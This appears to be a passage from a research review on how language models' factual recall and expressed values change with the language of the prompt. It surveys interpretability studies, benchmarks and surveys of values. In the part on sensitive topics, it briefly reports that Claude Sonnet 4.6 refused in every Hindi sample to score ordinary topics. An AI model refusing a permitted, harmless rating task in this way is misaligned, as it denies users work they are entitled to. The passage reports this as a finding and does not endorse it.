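| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Korean | 67% | 84% | 76% |

On this measure, Qwen3-14B could not tell true statements from false ones in Korean. It answered "false" more than three-quarters of the time, at about the same rate for true statements as for false ones.

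Gemini's results were much steadier, but Gemini had written the sentences, and models tend to do better on text they wrote. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese, so its results in those languages may not apply to the languages it does support. Mistral Nemo, another small open model, had a milder version of the same problem. It accepted nearly as many true statements in Korean as in English, but rejected 56% of the false ones, compared with 75% in English.

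### Facts with several correct answers

Manev compared repeated answers from four open models from 2025 (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick) across six languages and seven kinds of fact. The Jensen–Shannon distance between languages ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean.

The average distance depended more on the kind of fact than on the pair of languages. It was 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religion, 0.40 for a person's or thing's city of origin, and 0.41 for occupation.

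Different answers can both be correct, so the larger figures do not show that the models made more mistakes. Many people have several occupations, and one answer may be more specific than another ("Catholicism" rather than "Christianity"). A model that calls someone an actor in English and a director in Bulgarian may be right both times, although users of the two languages get different impressions of that person.

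### Which facts and languages are worst affected

A change of language reduces a model's ability to recall uncommon facts much more than its ability to reason. On a corrected set of translated school mathematics problems, Bajpai and colleagues found a gap of only 0.4 points between English and other languages for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 8 points on ECLEKTIC. The effect is largest for difficult facts. Park and colleagues grouped their statements by the number of languages in which a model accepted the true version. Llama and Mistral fell further behind in Korean and Japanese at rejecting the false versions when that number was lower.

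Differences between subjects are harder to judge. In *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, Xing, He and colleagues (2024) used a separate language model to measure how similar in meaning answers were across 12 languages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-3.5 scored 0.80 on geography but 0.65 on films. Correct answers in different languages scored about 0.87 in both subjects, so the way films and places are named doesn't fully explain the gap. The four open models tested also scored higher on geography than on films.

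A model's answers about facts that change over time sometimes differ between languages. When Xing and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which team Lionel Messi played for, it named Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish but Barcelona, his previous club, in Chinese and Japanese. It is less clear that answers about such facts are generally less consistent than answers about other facts. The correlation between languages was 0.51 for how up to date GPT-3.5's answers were and 0.49 for how accurate its answers to ordinary questions were.

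A change of writing system makes facts harder to recall. Across the 20 models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, the average HAT score on ECLEKTIC was 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on the mathematics problems. Goldman and colleagues saw the same effect in Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose transfer score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. The score was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, although the test has only 16 German questions.

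Models make more factual errors in languages with little training text, even about local matters. In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, the average error rate for facts about other countries was 30% in the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, French and Japanese) and 54% in the low-resource ones (Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai). For facts about a language's own country, the rates were 4% and 30%. The models were therefore wrong about as often on local facts in the low-resource languages as on foreign facts in the high-resource ones. They did better in Swahili and Turkish than in the other low-resource languages, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the Latin alphabet those two languages use.

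The loss can also differ by direction. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average transfer score was 79% for facts from Hindi articles tested in other languages, but 60% for facts from other languages tested in Hindi. The test's design may explain part of the difference. Indian websites and newspapers publish a lot in English, so a model's training data could have included some of the "Hindi" facts in English, even though English Wikipedia had no article on them.

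## Why does a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

To name the capital of Canada, a language model has to recognise Canada, retrieve the name of its capital and put that name into the language of the question. Any of these steps could cause an error. The model computes in layers, so researchers can look for the step that fails. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal state. The final token's state at the last layer determines which word comes next.

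### The path of a fact through the layers

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced this path by patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher could copy the final token's state at some layer of a run on the English prompt "France's capital is" into the same layer of a run on the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). If the copied state contains the answer, the Spanish run will name Paris. If it contains only an instruction to name a capital in English, the run will output "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín".

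When the English state was patched into the Spanish prompt in the layers just before the answer forms, it often supplied the relation ("capital of") and the output language, while the Spanish prompt supplied the country. An English instruction could work on a Spanish subject only if the model represented subjects in much the same way in both languages.

Another pairing kept the country and changed the relation, for example by patching "France's capital is" into the Spanish version of "The official language of France is". In two of the three models, XGLM and EuroLLM, patches in the middle layers often produced the capital in Spanish, so the state at that depth held the relation but not yet the output language. These two models therefore determine the relation first, then the output language, and then the answer. In the third, mT5, which has a separate component for reading the prompt, the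 relation and the output language arrived at about the same time.

Fierro and colleagues used only facts that the models got right. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared correct answers with wrong ones, using LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and the small BLOOM-560M in seven. They mainly used the logit lens, which shows what words an intermediate state would produce if it were the final one. At each layer, they recorded how highly the correct answer ranked in the language of the question and in English.

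When LLaMA2 answered correctly, the answer began to rise in rank at about layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. At layer 28 the English version began to fall, while the version in the language of the question kept rising to the top. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, these changes began at layers 15 and 19.

Most of the words that the lens found in LLaMA2's middle and upper layers were English, whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM, the words were a mix of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in the Latin alphabet. English made up 90% of LLaMA2's training text and 31% of BLOOM's, so the words in the shared middle stage seem to come mostly from the languages that dominate the training data.

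### Recognising the name

Shared middle layers help little if the model doesn't recognise the subject of the question. Piratla and colleagues tested the effect of names using translated questions from ECLEKTIC, the test of facts found in only one language's Wikipedia. They restored the names to their source-language spelling, so a Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti would contain the name in Hindi script. This recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost when the language changed, so the rest of the question accounted for less of the loss than the names did.

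*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tested names alone by giving models two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asking whether both belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of 601 matching pairs written in the Latin alphabet, but only 8.5% of the same pairs in Devanagari, the script Marathi normally uses. It rejected more than 99% of non-matching pairs in both scripts.

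The model's internal scores distinguished matching from non-matching pairs much better than its answers did. Matching pairs usually got a higher score for "yes" than non-matching pairs, but that score was still lower than the score for "no". Gopal and colleagues used separate examples to choose one constant, then added it to every score. In Devanagari, the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs rose from 52.5% to 87.9%.

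Some of that success doesn't require knowing who the people are, because two names for one person often look alike. A simple program that compared spellings scored 93.3% on the same pairs. When Gopal and colleagues chose more similar names for the non-matching pairs, the program's score fell to 79.6%, while a classifier using the model's internal states still scored 90.8%. The states therefore contain information beyond the program's measures of spelling, though perhaps not knowledge of who the people are.

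The number of tokens in a name doesn't explain the difference between scripts either. Converting names automatically into Latin letters cut their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 8 and 10 but didn't reliably improve the answers. Using the names' usual Latin spellings did improve them.

A name can also be recognisable in a language where it rarely appears. Piratla and colleagues found Pavagadh, a hill in India, on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but models could say in almost every language which part of a goddess's body fell there, according to legend. Across ECLEKTIC, the number of languages that mention a name poorly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly.

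### Losing the answer at the last step

When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 answers "Toronto" in Chinese, even though "Ottawa" appears in English in its middle layers. Wang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly among questions that a model answered correctly in English and wrongly in another language. The correct answer rose in the ranking in the middle layers, as it did in successful cases, but a wrong answer overtook it during the switch to the output language.

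They then tried to bypass the layers where this happened. If *h*ₙ is the final token's state at layer *n* and *h*_N its state at the last layer, their shortcut replaces everything in between with one linear function:

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b$$

Wang and colleagues estimated the matrix *W* and the vector *b* separately for each language, from 25 correctly answered questions for each kind of fact. The shortcut starts at layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. It is a general rule for turning the late internal state into an output in a given language, and they applied it to all the questions.

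| Method | LLaMA2 accuracy | BLOOM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Further training on the same number of facts | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |

The shortcut removed about 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. The test included the questions used to fit the shortcut, but the models already answered those correctly, so they can't have inflated the gain. Fixing some of the remaining conversion errors may require a more flexible function than a linear one, but many of the errors probably arise earlier.

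*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on simple facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and the model got only 21.3% right. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first at around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first. These errors can include facts the model doesn't know in English either, so their share doesn't measure how often knowledge failed to transfer.

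Lu and colleagues reduced both kinds of error without teaching the model any new facts. To improve conversion, they took the average difference between the model's states when translating a word and when recalling a fact, and added it to the state at layer 21. The share of correct English answers that the model converted successfully rose from 40% to 68%. To improve retrieval, they averaged the states from prompts containing five worked examples and added the result at layer 3. Together, the two additions raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

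The same additions worked for all the languages and kinds of fact, so they could not have supplied the answers, and many of the missing facts must already have been in the network. However, putting five worked examples in the prompt helped even more, which suggests that part of the problem was recognising what kind of answer the question needed.

*PolyFact* (2026) describes the same late failure, in which the English answer ranks high in the later layers while its equivalent in the target language stays low. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) found a different problem near the output. They took sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", wrote the subject in Arabic or Tamil, and left the rest in English. They used a version of RankC to compare the model's most likely next words with those for the all-English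 sentence.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement began to recover in the middle layers, then dropped at the last layer. The foreign name may have caused this drop by making the model more likely to continue in that name's language. The drop can't be a failure to translate the answer out of English, because both versions of the sentence required an English answer.

The limiting layer also differs between models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, agreement for languages unlike English declined throughout the network. Copying selected activations from the all-English run into the mixed one improved agreement in the small Llama but not in the large one. In XLM-R, an older type of model that fills in blanks, the same copying helped the large version but not the small one. So a single repair at a fixed depth is unlikely to work in every model.

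### Knowledge locked in its source language

Another explanation is that the fact is not available outside the language in which the model learned it. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) stated this idea in an influential early paper, *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They noted that models translated text in the prompt almost as well as dedicated translation systems but struggled to use stored knowledge across languages, an obstacle they called a crosslingual knowledge barrier.

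If the barrier between languages is complete, training a model on a fact in English should not help it answer questions about that fact in Persian. It would have to guess, and repeating the question would not improve its guesses, which should show no particular connection with its English answer.

In their best-known test, Chua and colleagues gave models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the question and options in a random mixture of five European languages. GPT-4's score fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6%. But the models tended to avoid options in a foreign language. They scored worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and better than in plain English when only one wrong option was in a foreign language.

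Giving GPT-4 five worked examples with similarly mixed languages raised its score to 77.7%, so part of the drop comes from the odd format, although examples would probably have raised its English score as well. In a more direct test, Chua and colleagues trained models further on English text about Harry Potter and on invented facts about 200 nonexistent authors. The models improved in English but still did worse when asked about the same facts in French, German, Spanish or Italian.

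Chua and colleagues did not know what the original training data contained in each language in either test. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained in English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. In one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts, so the model could only have learned those facts in English.

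In the test, the model chose among five answers. Four were wrong but plausible, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Facts the model got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| All mentions of the subjects deleted | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
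| A similar amount of other text deleted | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |

The last two columns also show accuracy in Persian. Deleting the subjects lowered accuracy by 14 points, while deleting a similar amount of unrelated text didn't lower it, so the model had learned much of what it knew in Persian from Persian text. Some knowledge also transferred from English. With the subjects deleted, the model did 15.5 points better in Persian on facts it knew in English than on those it didn't. The difference was only 3.4 points in the model that had seen no Persian.

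Facts transferred from English to Persian more often when the English text mentioned their subject more often. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy in Persian was close to that of the model with no Persian training, even when the model knew the fact in English. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, accuracy was around half. Facts about Iranian subjects hardly transferred. These subjects had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for internationally famous ones.

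The deletions also removed the subjects' names in Persian script, so the model might have known the facts but not recognised the names. Oji and colleagues checked this by putting the names back in sentences that revealed nothing about the facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive sentences gave the model a shallow representation of each Persian name, unconnected to what it had learned in English.

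These results fit the earlier experiment by Gaber and colleagues, in which almost nothing passed between two copies of English with separate tokens. They also fit *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which found that models recall a fact better in a given language the more often it appears in the training text. There is therefore strong evidence that small models' knowledge is mostly locked in the language they learned it in. Commercial models are far larger and train on far more text, so they may not fail for the same reason.

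### Answers that scatter more widely

Piratla and colleagues argue that a model usually misses a fact in the target language because it gives its preferred answer less consistently there, even though that answer is the same in both languages.

They illustrate the difference with Kreeda Bharti. If the name meant nothing to a model in Hebrew, it might guess any year from 1500 BC to 2024. If it had the fact but was less sure of it, its guesses might spread around the right year, say 1992 ± 30. The average of 100 guesses around 1992 would typically be within about three years of it, since 30/√100 = 3. The average of 100 random years from the whole range would be around AD 262, and more guesses would bring the average closer to that wrong date.

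At its default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with years that averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. At temperature zero it always answered 1986, which was wrong, so Piratla and colleagues kept the default temperature and combined repeated answers.

Most answers are not numbers, so their formal model treats each possible answer *i* as a separate category with a score *z*ᵢ. In the source language, the probability of answer *i* is

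$$P_s(i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_s z_i}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_s z_k}}$$

A larger α concentrates the probability on the top answer. An error in the target language is unbiased if it is centred on the model's answer in the source language, whether or not that answer is true. In that case, the target language has the same scores as the source language but a smaller α, written α_t, so the answers keep their order and the distribution is flatter. When the error is biased, the target language has different scores and a different top answer. The proportion of cases in which the error is unbiased, π, is unknown.

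Two propositions explain why repeated answers separate the cases. If the error is biased, the chance that the two languages agree falls towards zero as the scatter shrinks. If it is unbiased, that chance rises. Suppose there are only three possible years, and α_t is half of α_s in the unbiased case:

| | 1992 | 1986 | 2001 | Agrees with Hindi, one reply each | Agrees with Hindi, most common of ten |
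|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82% | 9% | 9% | | |
| Hebrew, unbiased | 60% | 20% | 20% | 53% | 89% |
| Hebrew, biased | 20% | 60% | 20% | 24% | 6% |

A third proposition concerns confidence, the probability of the top answer. If *c*ₛ is the confidence in the source language, *m* the number of possible answers and γ = α_t/α_s, then for unbiased errors the confidence in the target language is at least

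$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-c_s}{c_s}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

With three answers and γ = 0.5, a model that is 82% confident in Hindi will be at least 60% confident in Hebrew, as in the table, and one that is 98% confident in Hindi will be at least 83% confident in Hebrew. The gap between languages should therefore be small for facts the model is sure of in the source language, but this isn't guaranteed if the error is biased.

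### The ten-sample experiment

Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each question ten times per language. For ECLEKTIC, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated one average for the source language and another for the other eleven languages combined. As they included more answers, the two averages moved closer together in all five models.

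Even correct answers in different languages are some distance apart, because their wording differs. Piratla and colleagues therefore counted the error on a question as unbiased if the distance after ten answers was no larger than they would expect from wording alone. They estimated π at about 90% this way, and at about 95% on the mixed-language version of MMLU, where they could compare the chosen options directly. When they checked some of the remaining cases, they found translation errors, such as a Chinese version that turned the "Rock Basement" festival into "Rock Cellar".

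The prediction about confidence also held. On MMLU and on the ECLEKTIC questions that ask for a year, the model's answers agreed across languages more often when it was more confident in the source language, and the gap between languages nearly vanished at high confidence.

In another experiment, Piratla and colleagues reduced the variation within a single reply by showing the model the same question in several languages at once. They left out the source language and any others written in the same script, so that the prompt would not reveal the original spelling of a name. The table compares results for the question alone and for the question with five translations. "Right in both" is the overall success score from ECLEKTIC.

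| Model | Gap in accuracy, ordinary question | Gap, five translations added | Right in both, before | Right in both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 points | 3.1 points | 40.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 51.3% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 points | −1.7 points | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 6.0 points | 3.4 points | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4 points | 8.5 points | 23.7% | 35.7% |

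DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, at 12 points. This is weaker evidence for the variance account than its size suggests, because translating the question into English before answering helped that model slightly more, raising its score to 36.2%. If DeepSeek-R1 can recall some facts only through English, both methods would help for that reason. Added translations give the model more ways to recall a fact as well as making its answers steadier. The ten repeated answers are a cleaner test because they add no information to the prompt.

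### How far the variance account goes

Even the repeated answers leave some doubt about the 90% figure. A model that had never learned when Kreeda Bharti began could still guess the late twentieth century from knowing that it is an Indian sports organisation, and the average of its guesses might well be close to 1992. Exact matches are more convincing than averages. For three of the four models shown, the most common of ten answers to the year questions was right about equally often in the source and target languages. But there are only about 70 such questions, too few to rule out a moderate gap.

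The two estimates of π are also biased toward the variance account. Averaging eleven target languages can hide a consistent error in one of them, especially if another errs in a different direction. The MMLU estimate counts only part of a disagreement. If a model gives option A a 60% probability in English and 45% in the mixed version, where B is ahead, the score records a mismatch of 0.15 rather than 1. The preferred answer therefore probably changes on more than 5% of questions.

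Adding translations helped less reliably outside the largest languages. When facts from Hebrew were tested in Indonesian, or the reverse, adding five translations lowered the share answered correctly in both languages from 46.6% to 31.0% for GPT-5 and from 26.8% to 14.6% for GPT-5 mini. The samples are small, but Piratla and colleagues limit their own conclusion to languages well represented in the training data.

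In the older and smaller models, many errors are clearly biased in Piratla and colleagues' sense. If LLaMA2 ranks "Ottawa" first in English and "Toronto" first in Chinese, asking ten times in Chinese would mostly produce "Toronto" again. Both accounts can therefore be right, but about different models. Small models often lack a usable connection between languages, while the strongest models of 2025 seem to have one that works inconsistently.

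Piratla and colleagues leave open why the answers vary more in the target language. In their experiment with names, much of the trouble came from recognising the subject. A model that only weakly recognises a name could plausibly become less certain of the right answer without favouring a different one. They also wonder whether contradictions between languages in the training text teach models to spread probability across several answers. Neither idea has been tested directly yet.

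Both tests consist of settled questions, and each ECLEKTIC fact comes from an article in a single language. No group disputes the founding date of Kreeda Bharti in the Hebrew training text, for example. With a disputed island or a moral question, the text in each language may support a different answer, and the model may give that answer consistently. The difference between languages would then be a bias, and taking the most common of ten answers would make it more pronounced. A high value of π for founding dates and exam questions is therefore no reason to expect differences over disputed claims or values to be mostly noise.

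## How much do expressed values change with the language?

A question about values has no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with opinion surveys. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether translating a question into a language moves a model's answer towards the opinions of people who speak it. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

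For one of Anthropic's own assistants, they compared the probability of each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. If *P*ₘ(*q*) is the model's distribution of answers to question *q*, *P*_c(*q*) the distribution in country *c*, and *D* the Jensen–Shannon distance, the similarity over *n* questions is

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\big(1 - D(P_m(q), P_c(q))\big)$$

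In English, the assistant's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to the opinions of people who speak those languages. In Russian, for example, the answers still resembled American and Canadian opinion more than Russian opinion.

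When asked in Turkish whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests, the assistant said they should, citing freedom of expression. In Turkey, 57% of respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the assistant chose the Turkish majority's option, so it had learned something about Turkish opinion that its answer in Turkish did not reflect.

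The assistant's knowledge of national opinion was often crude. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States. The assistant gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 74% when the prompt asked how a Russian would respond.

These results cover three target languages and a single model, which was trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans. The model also translated the questions, though native speakers checked the translations.

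### Questions that divide the languages

A model's answers can vary between languages without resembling the opinions of any country. Labat and colleagues looked only for variation between languages. They used the European Values Study's English original and its own translations into Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They began with more than thirty open models and ten questions, then kept the models whose most common answer made up over 40% of the total, twice the share expected from random choice among five options.

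Only seven models passed, all of them post-trained, and Labat and colleagues asked these models 14 more questions. With the answer options merged into agree, neutral and disagree, even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer only 77% of the time on average.

Labat and colleagues varied four features of the prompt: its language, the order of the options, their labels and the final character. After normalisation, language was the most informative about the answer in all seven models. Without normalisation, option order was slightly more informative than language in four of the seven. Because the ranking depends on normalisation, the safer conclusion is that changing the language affects the answers about as much as shuffling the options, and that both matter far more than the labels or the final character. On average, knowing the language removed between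 a sixth and a third of the uncertainty about a model's answer.

The effect of language varied greatly from statement to statement. The table shows the four statements on which the language was most informative, then the four on which it was least. Each row counts 56 answers, the most common one from each of seven models in each of eight languages.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Information from the language (bits) |
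|---|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 31 | 16 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Caring for a frail parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 34 | 12 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time | 12 | 12 | 32 | 0.39 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 8 | 18 | 30 | 0.38 |
| There are more important things to do than protect the environment | 0 | 2 | 54 | 0.16 |
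| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Men have more right to scarce jobs than women | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0.12 |

The counts in the first four rows combine differences between languages with differences between models. For example, Llama-3.1-70B agreed in all eight languages that caring for a frail parent is the child's duty, while Qwen2.5-7B agreed in two, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. For Qwen2.5-7B on this statement, the language supplied 0.88 bits of information, the most in the study.

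Some answers varied for reasons that had little to do with language. On the question of whether people exaggerate environmental threats, the models' answers had an average entropy of 1.34 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58, but language accounted for only 0.20 bits of that.

Labat and colleagues therefore accept neither the polyglot nor the multitude hypothesis as a general account. Most models were too unsteady to fit either, and the seven steadiest behaved more like polyglots on some questions and more like multitudes on others.

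The experiment covers 24 questions, each with a single wording per language. It does not compare the models' answers with those of the survey's respondents, so a difference between a model's French and Czech answers may not correspond to any difference between French and Czech opinion.

### Sensitive topics in newer models

A forum post from March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, covers OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6. Each model scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per topic and language.

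The Arabic prompts lowered the scores for abortion, homosexuality and premarital sex. They generally raised the scores for Islam, Christianity and religion as a whole. Since the scores for Christianity rose too, Arabic may bring out a more religious outlook in general, and not only the views of the majority faith. The scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. The typical difference between languages was modest, with an average standard deviation of 4.2 to 6.9 points, depending on the model.

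Two results don't fit a simple contrast between liberal answers in English and conservative answers in other languages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost everything a score between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. No other model did this in any language, and the post doesn't explain it. An average of the scores alone would leave out these refusals, which were probably the largest difference between languages in the test.

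The author lists several limits: the study covered only four languages and a small set of topics, translation does not preserve meaning perfectly, and a single number is a crude summary of a moral judgment. Models may also use the scale differently in different languages, giving higher or lower scores for the same opinion. But this difference could not easily explain the Arabic results, because some scores rose while others fell.

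### Verdicts on moral dilemmas

Survey questions cover general attitudes, but users often want a judgment about a particular situation. In one dilemma discussed in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

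To find the source of such reversals, they varied the language of the story separately from the language of the model's written reasoning. They tested all four combinations of languages on nine models, using 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's conduct and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted them by 3.5 points. The models therefore seem to have understood the story in much the same way in both languages, and to have diverged more while reasoning towards a verdict.

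The instructions may have exaggerated the effect of the reasoning language. One example prompt tells the model that it is a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which gives it an identity as well as a language. Machine translation is a less likely cause, because Li and colleagues found a similar ratio between the two effects when they repeated the test with a different translator.

Most of the 13 models compared in fully English and fully Chinese versions were more lenient in Chinese. On average, the models condemned 40% of the Reddit posters, while the forum's users had condemned 54%. That 14-point difference is larger than either effect of language.

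Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, looked for a cause in the societies where people speak each language. People who live under corrupt officials may see bribes as a practical necessity, and text in their language may carry this attitude. If models learn it, their verdicts should differ most between languages on cases where the right answer depends on whether institutions work.

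Six frontier models rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. In the first study, the prompts about institutions named the institution openly, for instance by asking about an informal payment to a government official for a permit. Ratings of these cases varied no more between languages than ratings of private matters such as deceiving a friend.

The second study added versions that left the state of the institutions ambiguous. The languages differed more on these than on private matters. However, the main planned comparison, between the ambiguous and explicit versions, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

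The differences were also small. In the ambiguous cases, the standard deviation across languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points on the five-point scale. Answers were stricter in Danish and Japanese and more permissive in Hindi and Bengali, especially about acts such as resisting an exploitative state. The models gave almost the same judgement in every language on favouring relatives over better-qualified candidates.

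This pattern fits the idea only loosely. Powdthavee compared the differences between languages with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom. Across all nine languages, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant. The relationship appeared only after he left out Chinese, which he did after seeing the results. Chinese answers were close to the Danish ones, although China and Denmark were the furthest apart on the three indices. The idea also doesn't explain why Hindi was the most permissive language even though Bengali had the lowest corruption score.

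### Do the changes match what speakers believe?

A model's English answers do not match opinion around the world, which leaves room for a change of language to improve the match. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national surveys. All five gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For the GPT-4 models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries and territories.

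*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) replicated the basic result with newer models, but only in English.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested the effect of language directly. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. Let *B* be a model's answer in English, *R* its answer in another language and *H* the distribution of answers from people whom the survey interviewed in that language. With *d* as a distance between 0 and 1, they calculated

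$$\text{shift} = d(R,B), \qquad \text{movement towards speakers} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

Suppose 70% of people interviewed in Arabic agree with a statement and 30% disagree. A model that disagrees in English is at a distance of 0.7 from them. If it agrees in Arabic, the distance falls to 0.3, so it has moved 0.4 towards them. If only 30% of the interviewees had agreed, the same change of answer would count as −0.4.

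The table compares the effect of changing only the language with the effect of also asking the model to predict how someone from a named country would answer.

| Model | Shift, language alone | Movement towards speakers, language alone | Movement, prediction for a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
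| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the models' answers, but on average brought them hardly any closer to the speakers' own, and Qwen's moved slightly further away. Some of the shift may be random, because Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer for each combination of model, question, country and prompt. An average over 101 questions could also hide real movement on a few, such as the religious topics in the forum test. When the models were making predictions, questions about religion gave some of the largest gains, while questions about trust in institutions remained difficult.

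The prediction results show that the models contain more information about national opinion than their own answers reflect, as the Turkish example suggested in 2023. They also help explain a study that seems to contradict Wedgwood's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that prompts in a country's own language improved the match with its survey answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons across eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt.

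They measured the match on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. For a question with *N* ordered options, it is

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W* is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows averages over the eight models for two of the countries.

| Prompt | Match with Chinese respondents | Match with German respondents |
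|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| The country's own language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, with an instruction to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| The country's own language, with the same instruction | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Using the country's language improved the match about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both improved it more. The gain of about 0.02 is larger than it looks because the scores fall in a narrow range. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the match in English ranged only from 0.786 with Egypt to 0.897 with the United States.

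However, Liu and colleagues asked the models what percentage of people would choose each option, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", rather than asking for the models' own opinions. A prompt in Chinese hinted at which humans to describe. The experiment is good evidence that models associate languages with populations, but it doesn't show that a user who asks for advice in Chinese will get answers based on Chinese values.

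Liu and colleagues found that the hint was less effective for Spanish, where the models may have described an average of the Spanish-speaking countries rather than the one being tested.

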